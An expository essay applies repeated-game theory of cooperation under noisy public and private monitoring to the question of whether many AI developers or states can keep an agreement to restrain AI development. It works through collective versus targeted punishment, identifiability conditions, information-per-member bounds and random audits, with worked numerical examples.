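# Cooperation among many players under noisy monitoring, and whether many AI developers can agree to restrain development

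## Why many developers are thought to make restraint impossible

Development restraint is an agreed limit on how fast, how far or in what way AI developers advance the capabilities of their models. Companies might agree on the limit themselves, or governments might agree on it and impose it on companies in their territory. It can be a full halt, a slower pace, or a duty to finish certain safety work before training the next model. The term does not cover rules about how people use existing models, for example in hiring or medicine, some of which governments already enforce.

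In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) describes a strict form of restraint in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and restrict research that would let someone reach the same capabilities with less computation. People could keep using existing models. Barnett argues that slowing development takes almost as much monitoring and verification as halting it, because either way a state has to know who is training what and convince its rivals that it is keeping its word.

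Many people believe that no agreement to restrain AI development can last once enough developers can build advanced AI. They expect that someone will cheat and that the others will either not notice or be unable to do anything about it. Because every developer can foresee this, they think, none will hold back in the first place.

The belief that large groups struggle to cooperate is much older than AI. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume imagined two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own in common. Each can easily tell what the other intends, and each knows that the project will fail if he neglects his share. Hume thought a thousand owners could never manage it, because they would struggle to agree on a plan and each would look for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson turned this into a general thesis in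 *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each member gets only a small part of the benefit of his own contribution, organising costs more, and one member's failure to contribute makes so little difference that no one reacts to it. So large groups tend not to act in their common interest, even when every member would gain.

Hume and Olson's thesis concerns large groups that lack institutions to secure their members' cooperation. Hume added that governments get bridges built and harbours opened where a thousand private people could not. Olson exempted groups that can coerce their members or offer selective incentives, his term for rewards and penalties that depend on what each member does.

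### The argument applied to AI

The usual argument is that having more developers makes breaches harder to detect, harder to punish and more tempting, and that a single developer outside the agreement may be enough to ruin it. These claims should be assessed separately because some have much better evidence than others.

Steven Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026) makes the fullest case that breaches would stay hidden. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and account for uranium. Koonin argues that AI inspectors have nothing comparable, because the methods are public, the chips are on sale, and a rented cloud cluster training a 70-billion-parameter model looks the same from outside as one running a weather forecast. Koonin counts "dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions" as participants in frontier development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina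 Favaro and Jack Clark, makes the milder claim that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

Training is also easier to hide as it requires fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 400 after five years at the low rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the high rate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), conclude that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as costs fall. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the trend to the point where widely accessible hardware is enough to build superintelligence.

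But Koonin presents this claim about where things are heading as if it described the present. A 70-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and a frontier model, by Barnett's figures, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a small number of factories make nearly all the high-end chips, so for now there is plenty to inspect.

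On punishment, Koonin compares AI labs with banks. Supervisors have power over a bank because it needs a charter and deposit insurance, whereas an AI lab that found its supervisor intolerable could move abroad or publish its models. No national supervisor has authority over the "thousands of actors worldwide" who work with published methods. Koonin also observes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on specific states. Such pressure takes substantial resources, and it is hard to imagine anyone applying it to hundreds of targets at once. Barnett concedes part of this, arguing that diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to comply, but that enough untracked hardware in such states could make tracking infeasible.

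The most vividly stated obstacle is the temptation to cheat. Favaro and Clark write that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* compares worst cases instead of likely ones. A country that pauses while a rival secretly continues may end up permanently subordinate, while a country caught cheating suffers only finite sanctions. A country that wants to avoid the larger regret therefore cheats. A reader replied that the AI itself might win the race, in which case the cheat would lose along with everyone else and have no reason to hurry.

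The worst-case comparison applies equally to one rival or fifty, but having more developers gives each one more reason to suspect that someone is cheating. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance of cheating in a given year, independently of the rest. The probability that all comply that year is then 95 percent for five developers and 37 percent for a hundred. To bring the hundred back up to 95 percent, each one's chance of cheating would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000. This arithmetic treats the 1 percent as fixed, however, and the dispute is over whether inspections and penalties can lower it.

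The number of developers matters most if a single breach is enough to make restraint fail. Some of the firmest statements of this view come from people who want a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the premise that any actor who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone, and infers that enforcement has to be global. Sceptics infer from the same premise that global enforcement is hopeless. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) rejects the premise. It likens the spread of AI to climate change, in which a great many self-interested actors add to a risk that builds up gradually. An agreement that restrains 95 percent of developers would achieve a good deal if harm accumulates in this way, but at best a delay if one developer's success is decisive.

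### Who disagrees, and about what

The best-known recent statement that restraint cannot work came from Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", since if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. But the essay's real obstacle is not the count of companies. Amodei thought that a common legal framework could handle the race among companies within democracies. The trouble was authoritarian states, which would carry on regardless and which nobody could compel to stop. (By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was proposing a plan for slower progress that included an attempt at global coordination.)

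Analysts at Chatham House, a London policy institute, also call cooperation on AI "near impossible", for reasons that have even less to do with the number of developers. They argue that the United States sees no gain in binding its own industry by treaty, that China will not accept inspections that open up its model weights, and that international institutions are weak. The deadlock they describe is mainly between two countries. If they are right, agreement can fail even when there are few parties, so the number of parties does not by itself decide whether restraint is possible.

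Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the problem is hard at all. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* had earlier listed, among common objections, that coordinating anything with the whole world seems "wildly tricky". Grace answers that it may not take the whole world. Four company heads who say AI poses a huge and imminent risk could talk to each other, and then to the leader of China. Grace asks pointed questions rather than offering a plan, and assumes that people so capable could work out the verification that Koonin thinks impossible. Barnett's view is somewhere between Grace's and Koonin's. More actors would make coordination harder, but governments can still act before the chips and the dangerous models have spread.

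### What repetition changes

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described the situation as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international means of slowing development. In that game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the others do, so all of them cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This holds when the game is played once, but it need not hold in a repeated game, in which the same players face the choice many times and can base later decisions on what they saw earlier. A developer tempted to cheat this year then has to consider how the others will respond next year.

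How much it thinks about that depends on its discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit next year counts for nine tenths of the same benefit now. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome in a repeated game. "Can" is the operative word, since the same patient players may also settle into permanent mistrust. (Whether an AI race repeats at all, or simply ends when somebody wins, is a separate objection.)

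The players also have to learn what the others did. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal of past conduct, such as a report published by an inspectorate. Under private monitoring, each player sees its own signal and does not know what the others saw, as when each government relies on its own spies. Either kind of signal may be noisy, and a noisy signal may give a false alarm, indicating a breach when every player has complied.

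The simplest result assumes that everyone observes everyone's conduct perfectly, without noise. A party earns *c* in each period of joint restraint. If it breaches alone, it earns *d* in that period, which is more than *c*. The agreement then collapses, and from the next period on everyone earns *p*, which is less than *c*. The collapse is a collective punishment, a response that hurts all parties.

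A party that always keeps its word receives *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − δ). A party that breaches receives *d* once and *p* ever after. Keeping its word is at least as good when

*c*/(1 − δ) ≥ *d* + δ*p*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*)

With *c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *p* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, so restraint holds among parties that value next year at least half as much as this one. If a breach endangers the party that commits it, *d* is smaller, and once *d* is no larger than *c*, restraint holds even among parties that place no value on future years.

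The number of parties, N, is not in the formula, so it matters only if it changes *c*, *d* or *p*, and it can change them in either direction. If developers share a fixed prize of 1 per period, each gets 1/N under restraint. A lone cheat takes the whole prize for one period, and open competition afterwards leaves everyone with nothing. The threshold is 1 − 1/N, which rises with N. If instead each developer's restraint costs it 1.5 and makes every developer, including itself, safer by 1, the threshold is 0.5/(N − 1), which falls as N rises.

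| Number of parties | Lowest δ that sustains restraint, fixed prize | Lowest δ that sustains restraint, shared safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

In the contest for a prize, parties with a δ of 0.95 can sustain cooperation in a group of at most 20. Where restraint protects everybody, a hundred parties need hardly any patience, because each would lose the restraint of ninety-nine others by breaching. AI development plausibly has features of both cases. A large number of parties therefore does not by itself rule out cooperation, at least when everyone sees everything, which is a demanding condition. In the shared-safety case, the threat is that all hundred parties abandon the agreement over a single breach. That threat does no harm as long as nobody breaches and nobody sees a breach that did not happen.

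### Parties, potential cheats and holdouts

Much of the disagreement about how many players there are comes from people counting different things. The parties to an agreement are those that join it, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) expects to be states, probably every state that could house frontier development. The possible violators are the companies, laboratories and state programmes that the agreement covers and that have the means to break it. A holdout has the same means but has not joined, so it breaks no promise by continuing development.

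The numbers of parties, potential cheats and holdouts can change independently. A treaty between the United States and China would have two parties and might cover a dozen companies. If ten more companies in those countries learned to train frontier models, there would still be two parties but nearly twice as many potential cheats. If a company in a third country learned to do so, there would be a holdout. If that country then signed, there would be three parties and no holdouts, so the increase in parties would be good news. A list of signatories can mislead because it leaves out the holdouts. In the early years of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the states outside it included France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, and several others with active weapons programmes.

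Grace's handful of leaders are prospective parties to an agreement, while Koonin's thousands are potential cheats or holdouts, depending on what their governments sign, so both could be right about their own number. Barnett's warning that a wider geographical spread of AI development would leave "more individual actors to appease" is also about parties, and about the bargaining before any agreement. The forum post *AGI in a vulnerable world* makes a related distinction between arms races among a few actors and a world in which a great many people can build artificial general intelligence, and suggests that the arms races may get more attention.

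Two rival hypotheses remain about how the number of developers affects restraint. The first is that past some number, no set of rules can make it worth each developer's while to hold back. Large groups should then fail whatever institutions they have, both in theory and in the historical record. The second is that the number of developers changes which rules work, so that rules suited to five developers fail with five hundred, but different rules succeed. In that case, failures should cluster around particular ways of monitoring and punishing, and some large groups that don't use those methods should keep cooperating.

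## Theory: what a shared but noisy signal can sustain

The threshold for δ derived above assumes that the agreement collapses only when somebody breaches it. The parties cannot arrange this when signals are noisy. Suppose ten developers agree to cap their training runs, and the only evidence they all see is a yearly estimate of the industry's total electricity use. If the estimate is high one year, somebody may have trained a model in secret, or a hot summer may have raised electricity use. If the developers never respond to high estimates, each can train in secret and blame the weather. To deter breaches, they must respond, which means sometimes imposing the punishment when everyone has complied.

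### Price wars that no firm provoked

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms sell an identical product and agree to hold back output to keep the price up. Each firm knows its own output and sees the market price, but does not see what the others produce. The price also moves with demand, which no firm observes directly, so a low price may mean that demand was weak or that a firm overproduced.

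The firms settle on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each produces its restricted share. When the price falls below it, they all switch to the Cournot output, the amount each would choose without a cartel, for a fixed number of periods and then return to their restricted shares. A firm that overproduces earns more now but raises the chance of such a price war, which lowers every firm's profits. In equilibrium, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

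Every firm can do this calculation for every other firm, so they all know that nobody has overproduced. They also know that a low price was caused by weak demand, and they start the price war anyway. Green and Porter explain why firms can't ignore the price even when everyone has always complied. If they did, overproducing would no longer risk a price war, and firms would start doing it. Once a war has begun, no firm gains by restricting its output alone.

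Green and Porter give the example of a trade association that sends its members price data every week. In a normal week there is a 2.5 percent chance that the price falls below the trigger, and a war lasts ten weeks. On average, forty weeks of cooperation precede each war, so the industry spends a fifth of its time in price wars although no firm ever breaks the agreement. An outsider looking at that record would probably conclude that the cartel kept falling apart, when in the model it could not survive without the wars. (Green and Porter thought that American railways in the 1880s behaved much like this.)

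Noise also lowers the firms' profits between price wars. Green and Porter report that the most profitable cartel of this kind restricts output less than a monopolist would, because firms then have less temptation to cheat, and fewer and shorter price wars are enough to deter them. By the same logic, developers who can't monitor each other well might do better with a loose cap on training than with a strict one.

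All firms suffer together in the model because it assumes that they can vary only how much they produce and that they all face the same price. They therefore could not single out a firm even if they suspected it.

### What a false alarm costs

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) made it possible to calculate the loss. In the simplest case, the only public signals are alarm and no alarm. Each party gets 1 in each period of joint restraint and 0 in each period after the agreement breaks down. A party that breaches gets 1 + *g* in that period. An alarm sounds with probability *p* if everyone complies and with a higher probability *q* if one party breaches.

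After an alarm, the parties hold a public lottery that ends the agreement for good with probability *b*. The lottery stands in for anything that makes the punishment milder than certain and permanent collapse, such as Green and Porter's wars of fixed length. Let *V* be the total value of the agreement to a party that complies, counting future periods at their discounted worth. It gets 1 now, and the agreement survives into the next period unless there is a false alarm and the lottery goes badly:

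*V* = 1 + δ(1 − *pb*)*V*

A party that breaches once gets *g* more now but faces the higher alarm probability. Breaching does not pay if

*V* ≥ 1 + *g* + δ(1 − *qb*)*V*

Substituting the first line into the second leaves

δ*b*(*q* − *p*)*V* ≥ *g*

Harsher punishment than this requires is wasteful, because false alarms set it off too. The best choice of *b* therefore makes the two sides equal, so that δ*bV* = *g*/(*q* − *p*). Putting that back into the first line gives *V* = 1 + δ*V* − *pg*/(*q* − *p*), and rearranging,

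(1 − δ)*V* = 1 − *g*/(*q*/*p* − 1)

The left-hand side is the value of the agreement per period, on the same scale as the payoffs of 1 and 0. No scheme that treats all parties alike achieves a higher value.

The same loss can be derived more quickly. Suppose each party loses *L* whenever there is an alarm. A breach raises the chance of an alarm by *q* − *p*, so *L* must be at least *g*/(*q* − *p*) to deter it. Even when everyone complies, an alarm occurs with probability *p* each period. At the smallest *L* that deters a breach, each party's expected loss per period is therefore *pg*/(*q* − *p*), the amount in the formula.

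Suppose the gain from a breach is 0.5 and the probability of a false alarm is 0.05. With perfect monitoring, the agreement would be worth 1 per period and would hold for any δ of at least 1/3.

| Chance of an alarm after a breach (*q*) | *q*/*p* | Best value per period | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.06 | 1.2 | restraint fails | none |

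In the last row the formula gives −1.5, which is worse than having no agreement. With these values of *g* and *p*, restraint is worth something only if *q* is above 0.075.

An inspectorate can make a failing agreement work without detecting more breaches, because the agreement depends on the ratio of *q* to *p*. If the inspectorate still detects only 6 percent of breaches but cuts false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 6 and the agreement is worth 0.9 per period to sufficiently patient parties.

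The formula for the value per period does not contain δ. Parties need some patience for the threat to work, but beyond that point more patience does not reduce the loss. In the middle row of the table, parties with a δ of 0.9 need a lottery that ends the agreement after 74 percent of alarms, and the agreement lasts 27 periods on average. With a δ of 0.99, ending it after 7 percent of alarms is enough, and it lasts 297 periods on average. But more patient parties also care more about a distant collapse, so the two effects cancel and the agreement is worth 0.75 in both cases.

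This requires setting the punishment to suit δ, which the drafters of an agreement can only guess. If they write in the 74 percent rule and the parties turn out to have a δ of 0.99, everyone still complies, but the agreement is worth only 0.21 per period because it collapses far more often than it needs to. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies strategies that remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ. Using such strategies would spare the drafters some of the guesswork. A version of the folk theorem holds under this requirement when monitoring is perfect, but how much the requirement rules out depends on the monitoring.

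Pearce and colleagues also distinguish patience from faster reporting. Under perfect monitoring the two have the same effect, but with noise, faster reporting can do harm. Suppose the inspectorate in the middle row publishes its findings only every second year, and the parties risk collapse only if both years brought an alarm. Parties that comply then have a 0.25 percent chance of two alarms in each two-year period, and a breach in one of the years raises it to 0.75 percent. The ratio is still 3, but the parties now bear the loss from deterrence once every two years instead of every year, so the loss falls by half and the agreement is worth about 0.87 per year. But such a rare punishment has to be very heavy, and only parties with a δ above about 0.99 have enough to lose to be deterred by it.

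### Moving value between parties

All these losses come from punishing everyone. Suppose instead that the inspectorate issues a separate finding on each developer, with the same error rates as in the middle row. It flags an honest developer 5 percent of the time and a cheat 15 percent of the time. A flagged developer pays a fine, which the others share equally. Since a breach gains a developer 0.5 and raises its chance of a fine by 10 percentage points, a fine of 5 is enough to deter it. On average, an honest developer pays 0.25 a year because of false alarms and receives 0.25 a year from false alarms about the others. The agreement is therefore worth 1 per year to it instead of 0.75, even though the inspectors are no more accurate.

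The same device works even at *q* = 0.06, where collective punishment fails at any δ. The fine then has to be 50, and honest developers pay and receive an average of 2.5 a year. That is a great deal of money to move around on weak evidence, but none of it disappears. (The arithmetic assumes that no developer can influence the findings on its rivals, since each would profit from having them flagged.)

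Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that parties can do much the same without money, by changing how they treat each other later. A flagged developer might get a smaller share of the permitted computation for some years while the others get more. Patience does help here. To a party with a δ of 0.9, future restraint is worth 9 today, so a penalty of 5 takes away more than half of that value. To a party with a δ of 0.99, future restraint is worth 99, so the same penalty requires only a small adjustment to its share. Small adjustments waste almost nothing, so the outcome approaches full efficiency as δ approaches 1.

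The theorem places statistical conditions on what the signals reveal. The first, individual full rank, requires that each party's actions be distinguishable from one another, so that no action produces the same signal probabilities as some mixture of that party's other actions. The second, pairwise identifiability, concerns telling parties apart. The central requirement, according to the abstract of *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, is that there are ways of playing the game such that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. The signals need not prove anything in a particular case. A finding that is slightly more likely when developer A cheats than when developer B does will meet the condition.

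The parties need this because punishment otherwise destroys value. Suppose a bad signal is equally likely whether A or B cheated. Deterring A requires making A worse off after that signal, and deterring B requires making B worse off after it too. Taking from A to give to B would reward B for cheating, so both have to lose, and nobody receives what they lose. The yearly estimate of total electricity use has this problem when all ten developers are under the same cap, because it doesn't show which of them cheated.

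A memo on the proof, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2010), sets out three versions of the theorem that do not require both conditions for every combination of actions. If every combination of definite actions meets pairwise identifiability, patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The same holds if at least one combination, possibly with players randomising, meets both conditions. To sustain outcomes that are worse for some player than any one-shot equilibrium, it is enough to add individual full rank for every combination of definite actions. The weaker versions are enough for development restraint, where the alternative is an open race that everyone likes less.

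The conditions can be met with few signals. *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame, 2013) puts the minimum number of possible signals at one less than the combined number of actions available to any two players. If each developer can only comply or breach, three signals are enough for almost any set of probabilities, however many developers there are, but a monitor that reports only alarm or no alarm has two, which is too few.

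Levine and colleagues held that equilibria like those in Green and Porter's cartel are inefficient "only because they are symmetric". Two firms that can each produce one unit or nothing could instead take turns producing. On the first firm's turn, the second can breach only by producing, which lowers the price, while the first can breach only by not producing, which raises it. An unexpectedly low price therefore points to the second firm, even though the price depends only on total output. Two developers that took turns training a large model could use total electricity use in the same way. If there were a third developer, however, the total could not show which of the two waiting their turn had cheated.

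Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, apply the theorem to a problem closer to a real agreement. In their model, firms have promised to tell each other about security breaches. In one version, each firm gains a fixed amount from every other firm that discloses and loses a fixed amount by disclosing itself, so in a single round every firm does better by concealing breaches. They add a rating system that gives an imperfect public assessment of how honestly the firms have reported, and show that the theorem's conditions then hold for any given number of firms, so sufficiently patient firms can keep disclosing. This is a mathematical result about an idealised rating system, not evidence that firms in such schemes do keep disclosing.

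Punishments that move value between players have another advantage over punishments that destroy it. In Green and Porter's model, firms that start a price war all know that nobody cheated, and they would all gain by agreeing to call it off. If they expect to do so, the threat of a price war deters no one. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (2006) identifies equilibria in which punishment never leaves the efficient set. The players then never all prefer to switch to a different equilibrium, because whoever is receiving the value would object.

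### How much patience, and for how many parties

Van der Schaar and colleagues point out that the 1994 theorem guarantees only that each target outcome can be sustained when δ is above some threshold, which is below 1 but may be very close to it. It gives no equilibrium for any particular δ. They also note that δ reflects both the players' patience and the probability that the game continues. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that somebody wins the AI race and the game ends, δ cannot be above 0.9, however much developers care about the future.

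Their own result avoids the problem when players interfere with each other so badly that it is best for them to use a resource one at a time. Two signals are then enough, and the required δ can be well below 1. This might apply to a training licence that rotates among developers, but it does not cover the more usual proposal, in which everyone does best by holding back together.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, show how patience trades off against the quality of monitoring. In any equilibrium, whether monitoring is public or private,

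gain from a breach ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ]

Detectability measures how far a breach shifts the probabilities of the signals, relative to the noise. For an alarm that sounds 5 percent of the time when everyone complies, detectability is 0.21 if a breach raises that rate to 15 percent. If a breach raises it only to 6 percent, detectability is 0.0021, a hundred times lower. If the variance of payoffs stays the same, δ has to rise from 0.9 to about 0.999 to compensate. Signals that barely distinguish a breach from compliance can therefore satisfy the identification conditions and still be useless to parties with any realistic patience.

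The 1994 theorem fixes the number of parties, N, and the monitoring before letting patience, δ, grow, so the patience it requires can depend on N. The δ that is high enough for a thousand developers may be far closer to 1 than the δ that is high enough for ten. Developers with a δ of 0.95 could therefore sustain restraint in a group of ten but fail in a group of a thousand without contradicting the theorem. How fast the threshold rises depends on how much the monitoring reveals about each member as the group grows.

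## Theory: how much information each added member requires

Suppose an inspectorate publishes one figure a year, its estimate of the share of members that complied, with a random error of about 5 percentage points. In a group of ten, one breach lowers the true share by 10 points, and the published figure will probably reflect it. In a group of a thousand, one breach lowers the share by a tenth of a point, which nobody could distinguish from the error.

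### Why small members escape notice

Edward Green in 1980 and Hamid Sabourian in 1990 studied groups in which the discount factor δ stays fixed and each member's influence on a shared signal shrinks as the group grows. They showed that this undermines cooperation, because members end up behaving almost as though each period were the last. Both assumed that payoffs depend on how many members take each action, not on which members do.

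Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, model one large player, such as a government, that deals with many small players and sees a noisy signal of what each of them did. Even with a separate signal for each, the small players become negligible as their number grows if the number of actions open to the large player stays bounded. A government with three possible responses, for example, can't tailor them to each of a thousand firms. Nabil al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky reached a similar conclusion in 2001 for repeated games in which the number of possible signals stays fixed.

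Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, put a number on the effect. They borrowed the idea of differential privacy, which computer scientists use to judge whether a published statistic gives away any one person's data. In the simplest version, let γ be the most by which one member's choice can change the probability of any event that the others might see. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 per period, no equilibrium can deter a breach that gains more than

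γ × δ/(1 − δ)

A breach raises the probability of a bad future by at most γ, and the whole future is worth at most δ/(1 − δ).

If the error in the inspectorate's yearly figure follows a bell curve and δ is 0.9, then with 100 members γ is about 0.08 and the limit is 0.72, which rules out very little. With 1,000 members, γ is about 0.008 and the limit is 0.07, so a member that would gain 0.2 from a breach will commit it.

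All these results hold patience fixed, and most describe only what happens as the group grows without limit. They don't show how much more patience or better monitoring would make up for a larger group.

### Measuring what monitors learn

In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) let group size, patience and monitoring quality all vary at once. In their model, each member's choice leads to an outcome that depends partly on luck, which is independent of everyone else's luck. The monitors' signal depends on the choices only through these outcomes. The noise level, π, is the lowest probability that any outcome has under any choice. With two choices and π = 0.1, a member that tries to comply accidentally exceeds the limit one time in ten, and a member that tries to breach accidentally stays within it just as often.

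Accidents of this kind are what make large groups hard to monitor. Without accidents, a signal that shows only whether anybody went over the limit is enough for a group of any size, because a single breach always sets it off. But if each member has a 1 percent chance of an accident in each period, and all 100 members of a group try to comply, the signal shows nobody over the limit only 37 percent of the time. With 1,000 members, this happens about once in 23,000 periods. A deliberate breach in the larger group therefore has almost no effect on the signal, since somebody else's accident would almost always have set it off anyway.

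To compare signals of different kinds, Sugaya and Wolitzky use channel capacity, a measure from information theory. Write *x* for the outcomes of all the members and *y* for the signal. The information that the signal carries about the outcomes is the average, over everything that might happen, of

ln [ probability of *y* given *x* / overall probability of *y* ]

Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the signal reduces an observer's uncertainty about the outcomes. Channel capacity, written C, is the highest mutual information that any mix of the members' choices can produce. A signal with M possible values has a capacity of at most ln M, so a yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most ln 2, which is about 0.693 nats, or one bit.

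Information per member is the signal's capacity, C, divided by the number of members, N. A yes-or-no signal about a group of 100 gives at most a hundredth of a bit per member, while a report with a separate finding on each member can give up to one bit per member, however large the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky list the market price in a cartel, the overall use of a shared resource and the output of a team as signals whose capacity stays fixed as the group grows. Measuring a price to more decimal places doesn't help, because noise limits how much information the price carries. The ratings on eBay and Airbnb cover each participant separately, so their capacity grows in proportion to the number of participants.

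### The most that monitoring can deter

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in any equilibrium, the gain that members pass up by not breaching is on average at most

√[ δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ] × κ × ū, where κ = √2 × (1 − 2π)/π

Here ū is the difference between the best and worst payoffs a member can get in one period. If each member would gain more than ū from a breach, they cannot all comply all the time.

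The proof starts from Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2023 inequality, given in the previous section, in which the limit depends on detectability and the variance of payoffs. It then adds a new step that links detectability to information. A member can affect the signal only through its own outcome, which is noisy, so a breach can shift the signal's probabilities a lot only if the signal reveals a lot about that member's outcome. Specifically, detectability is at most κ² times the information the signal carries about that outcome.

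Because the members' luck is independent, the amounts of information about each of them add up to at most C, an average of at most C/N per member. Substituting this bound into the 2023 inequality, with ū² in place of the variance, and averaging over the members gives the formula. The total can be well below C. For example, if every outcome is a coin toss, a signal that shows only whether an odd or even number of members went over the limit carries one bit about the group but no information about any one member.

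The limit grows with the square root of δ/(1 − δ), whereas in Pai and colleagues' formula it grows with δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99, these are about 10 and 99. The older arguments apply to one moment at a time. An agreement can make a member's whole future depend on its conduct in one particular year, but it can't do this for every year.

To see why, suppose an agreement reviews each member's record every T periods and then decides how to treat that member. Random variation in the number of bad signals over T periods is proportional to √T, so the probability that one extra bad signal changes the decision is proportional to 1/√T. If members are more patient, the time between reviews and the stakes of each review can both grow in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). The stakes multiplied by the probability that one signal changes the decision therefore grow only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ).

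With a yes-or-no signal, a payoff range of 1, a δ of 0.9 and a noise level of 0.25, κ² is 8 and the limit is √(9 × 0.693 × 8/N), or √(49.9/N). The limit falls below a breach gain of 0.2 only when the group has more than about 1,250 members. With 50 members it is about 1, the entire payoff range, so the theorem rules out nothing for a few dozen parties.

| δ | Group size above which one bit cannot deter a gain of 0.2, π = 0.25 | The same, π = 0.1 |
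|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 550 | 8,900 |
| 0.90 | 1,250 | 20,000 |
| 0.99 | 13,700 | 220,000 |

Restraint declines gradually as groups grow beyond these sizes. In the case that gives 1,250, the limit is 0.1 for a group of 5,000, so at most about half of the members' restraint can survive, averaged over members and periods. With 125,000 members, at most a tenth can survive.

The true thresholds are probably a good deal lower. For example, a payoff that ranges over 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and using that instead of ū² reduces 1,250 to about 310. Even a group below the threshold may be unable to cooperate. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement grows with group size. A group that doubles in size must double the information its monitoring produces or roughly halve its discount rate, 1 − δ, to stay at the same limit. If the signal is an aggregate with fixed capacity, the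 members can compensate only by becoming more patient.

The limit applies whether everyone sees the signal, each member sees a different part of it, or even a trusted mediator sees all of it and privately tells each member what to do. A group with too little information therefore can't make up for the shortage by changing who sees what.

The formula's limit on group size depends on the members' luck being independent. If members fall into blocks of ten, and luck is independent only between blocks, the formula uses ten times the capacity in place of C, and the threshold rises from 1,250 to 12,500. If all the members' luck may be linked, the formula no longer contains N and puts no limit on group size. It also puts no limit on the size of a group without accidents, since κ grows without bound as π approaches zero.

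The theorem concerns the average member, which matters when only a few members are tempted to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller and many buyers. Providing high quality costs the seller 1, while buyers have no reason not to buy when the quality is high. A single signal about the seller is enough for any number of buyers. With a noise level of 0.1, it works for any δ of at least 0.59. Similarly, a treaty with a hundred signatories may need to monitor only the few that could train a frontier model.

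### Random audits

Random auditing is a simple way to keep information per member constant. Each period, the inspectorate audits each member with the same probability, η, and publishes the results. At an audit rate of 5 percent, it conducts about 5 audits in a group of 100 and about 500 in a group of 10,000. The larger group costs more to inspect, but each member faces the same risk of inspection.

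The size of the sanction needed to deter a breach doesn't depend on N either. An audited member has a bad outcome with probability π if it tried to comply and 1 − π if it tried to breach, so a breach raises its risk of a sanction by η(1 − 2π). A targeted sanction deters a breach that gains *g* if it costs the member at least

*g* / [ η(1 − 2π) ]

With *g* = 0.2, π = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the sanction has to be 5. A member with δ = 0.9 has enough to lose, since the agreement's future is worth 9 to it. Like the fines in the previous section, such sanctions need not destroy value.

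But this arithmetic applies only to a single breach by a member in good standing. A member that has just lost 5 has only 4 left, which is less than the sanction needed to deter it. An honest member suffers a false alarm about once in 200 periods. False alarms therefore rarely put anyone in this position in a group of ten, but in a group of 10,000 they put about 50 honest members in it every period.

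Sugaya and Wolitzky show that patient members can overcome this difficulty. Their folk theorem covers random audits and holds when (1 − δ) × ln N is small enough relative to η. When a group grows from 10 to 10,000 members, ln N rises from 2.3 to 9.2, so the larger group needs at most about four times the audit rate, or a quarter of the discount rate.

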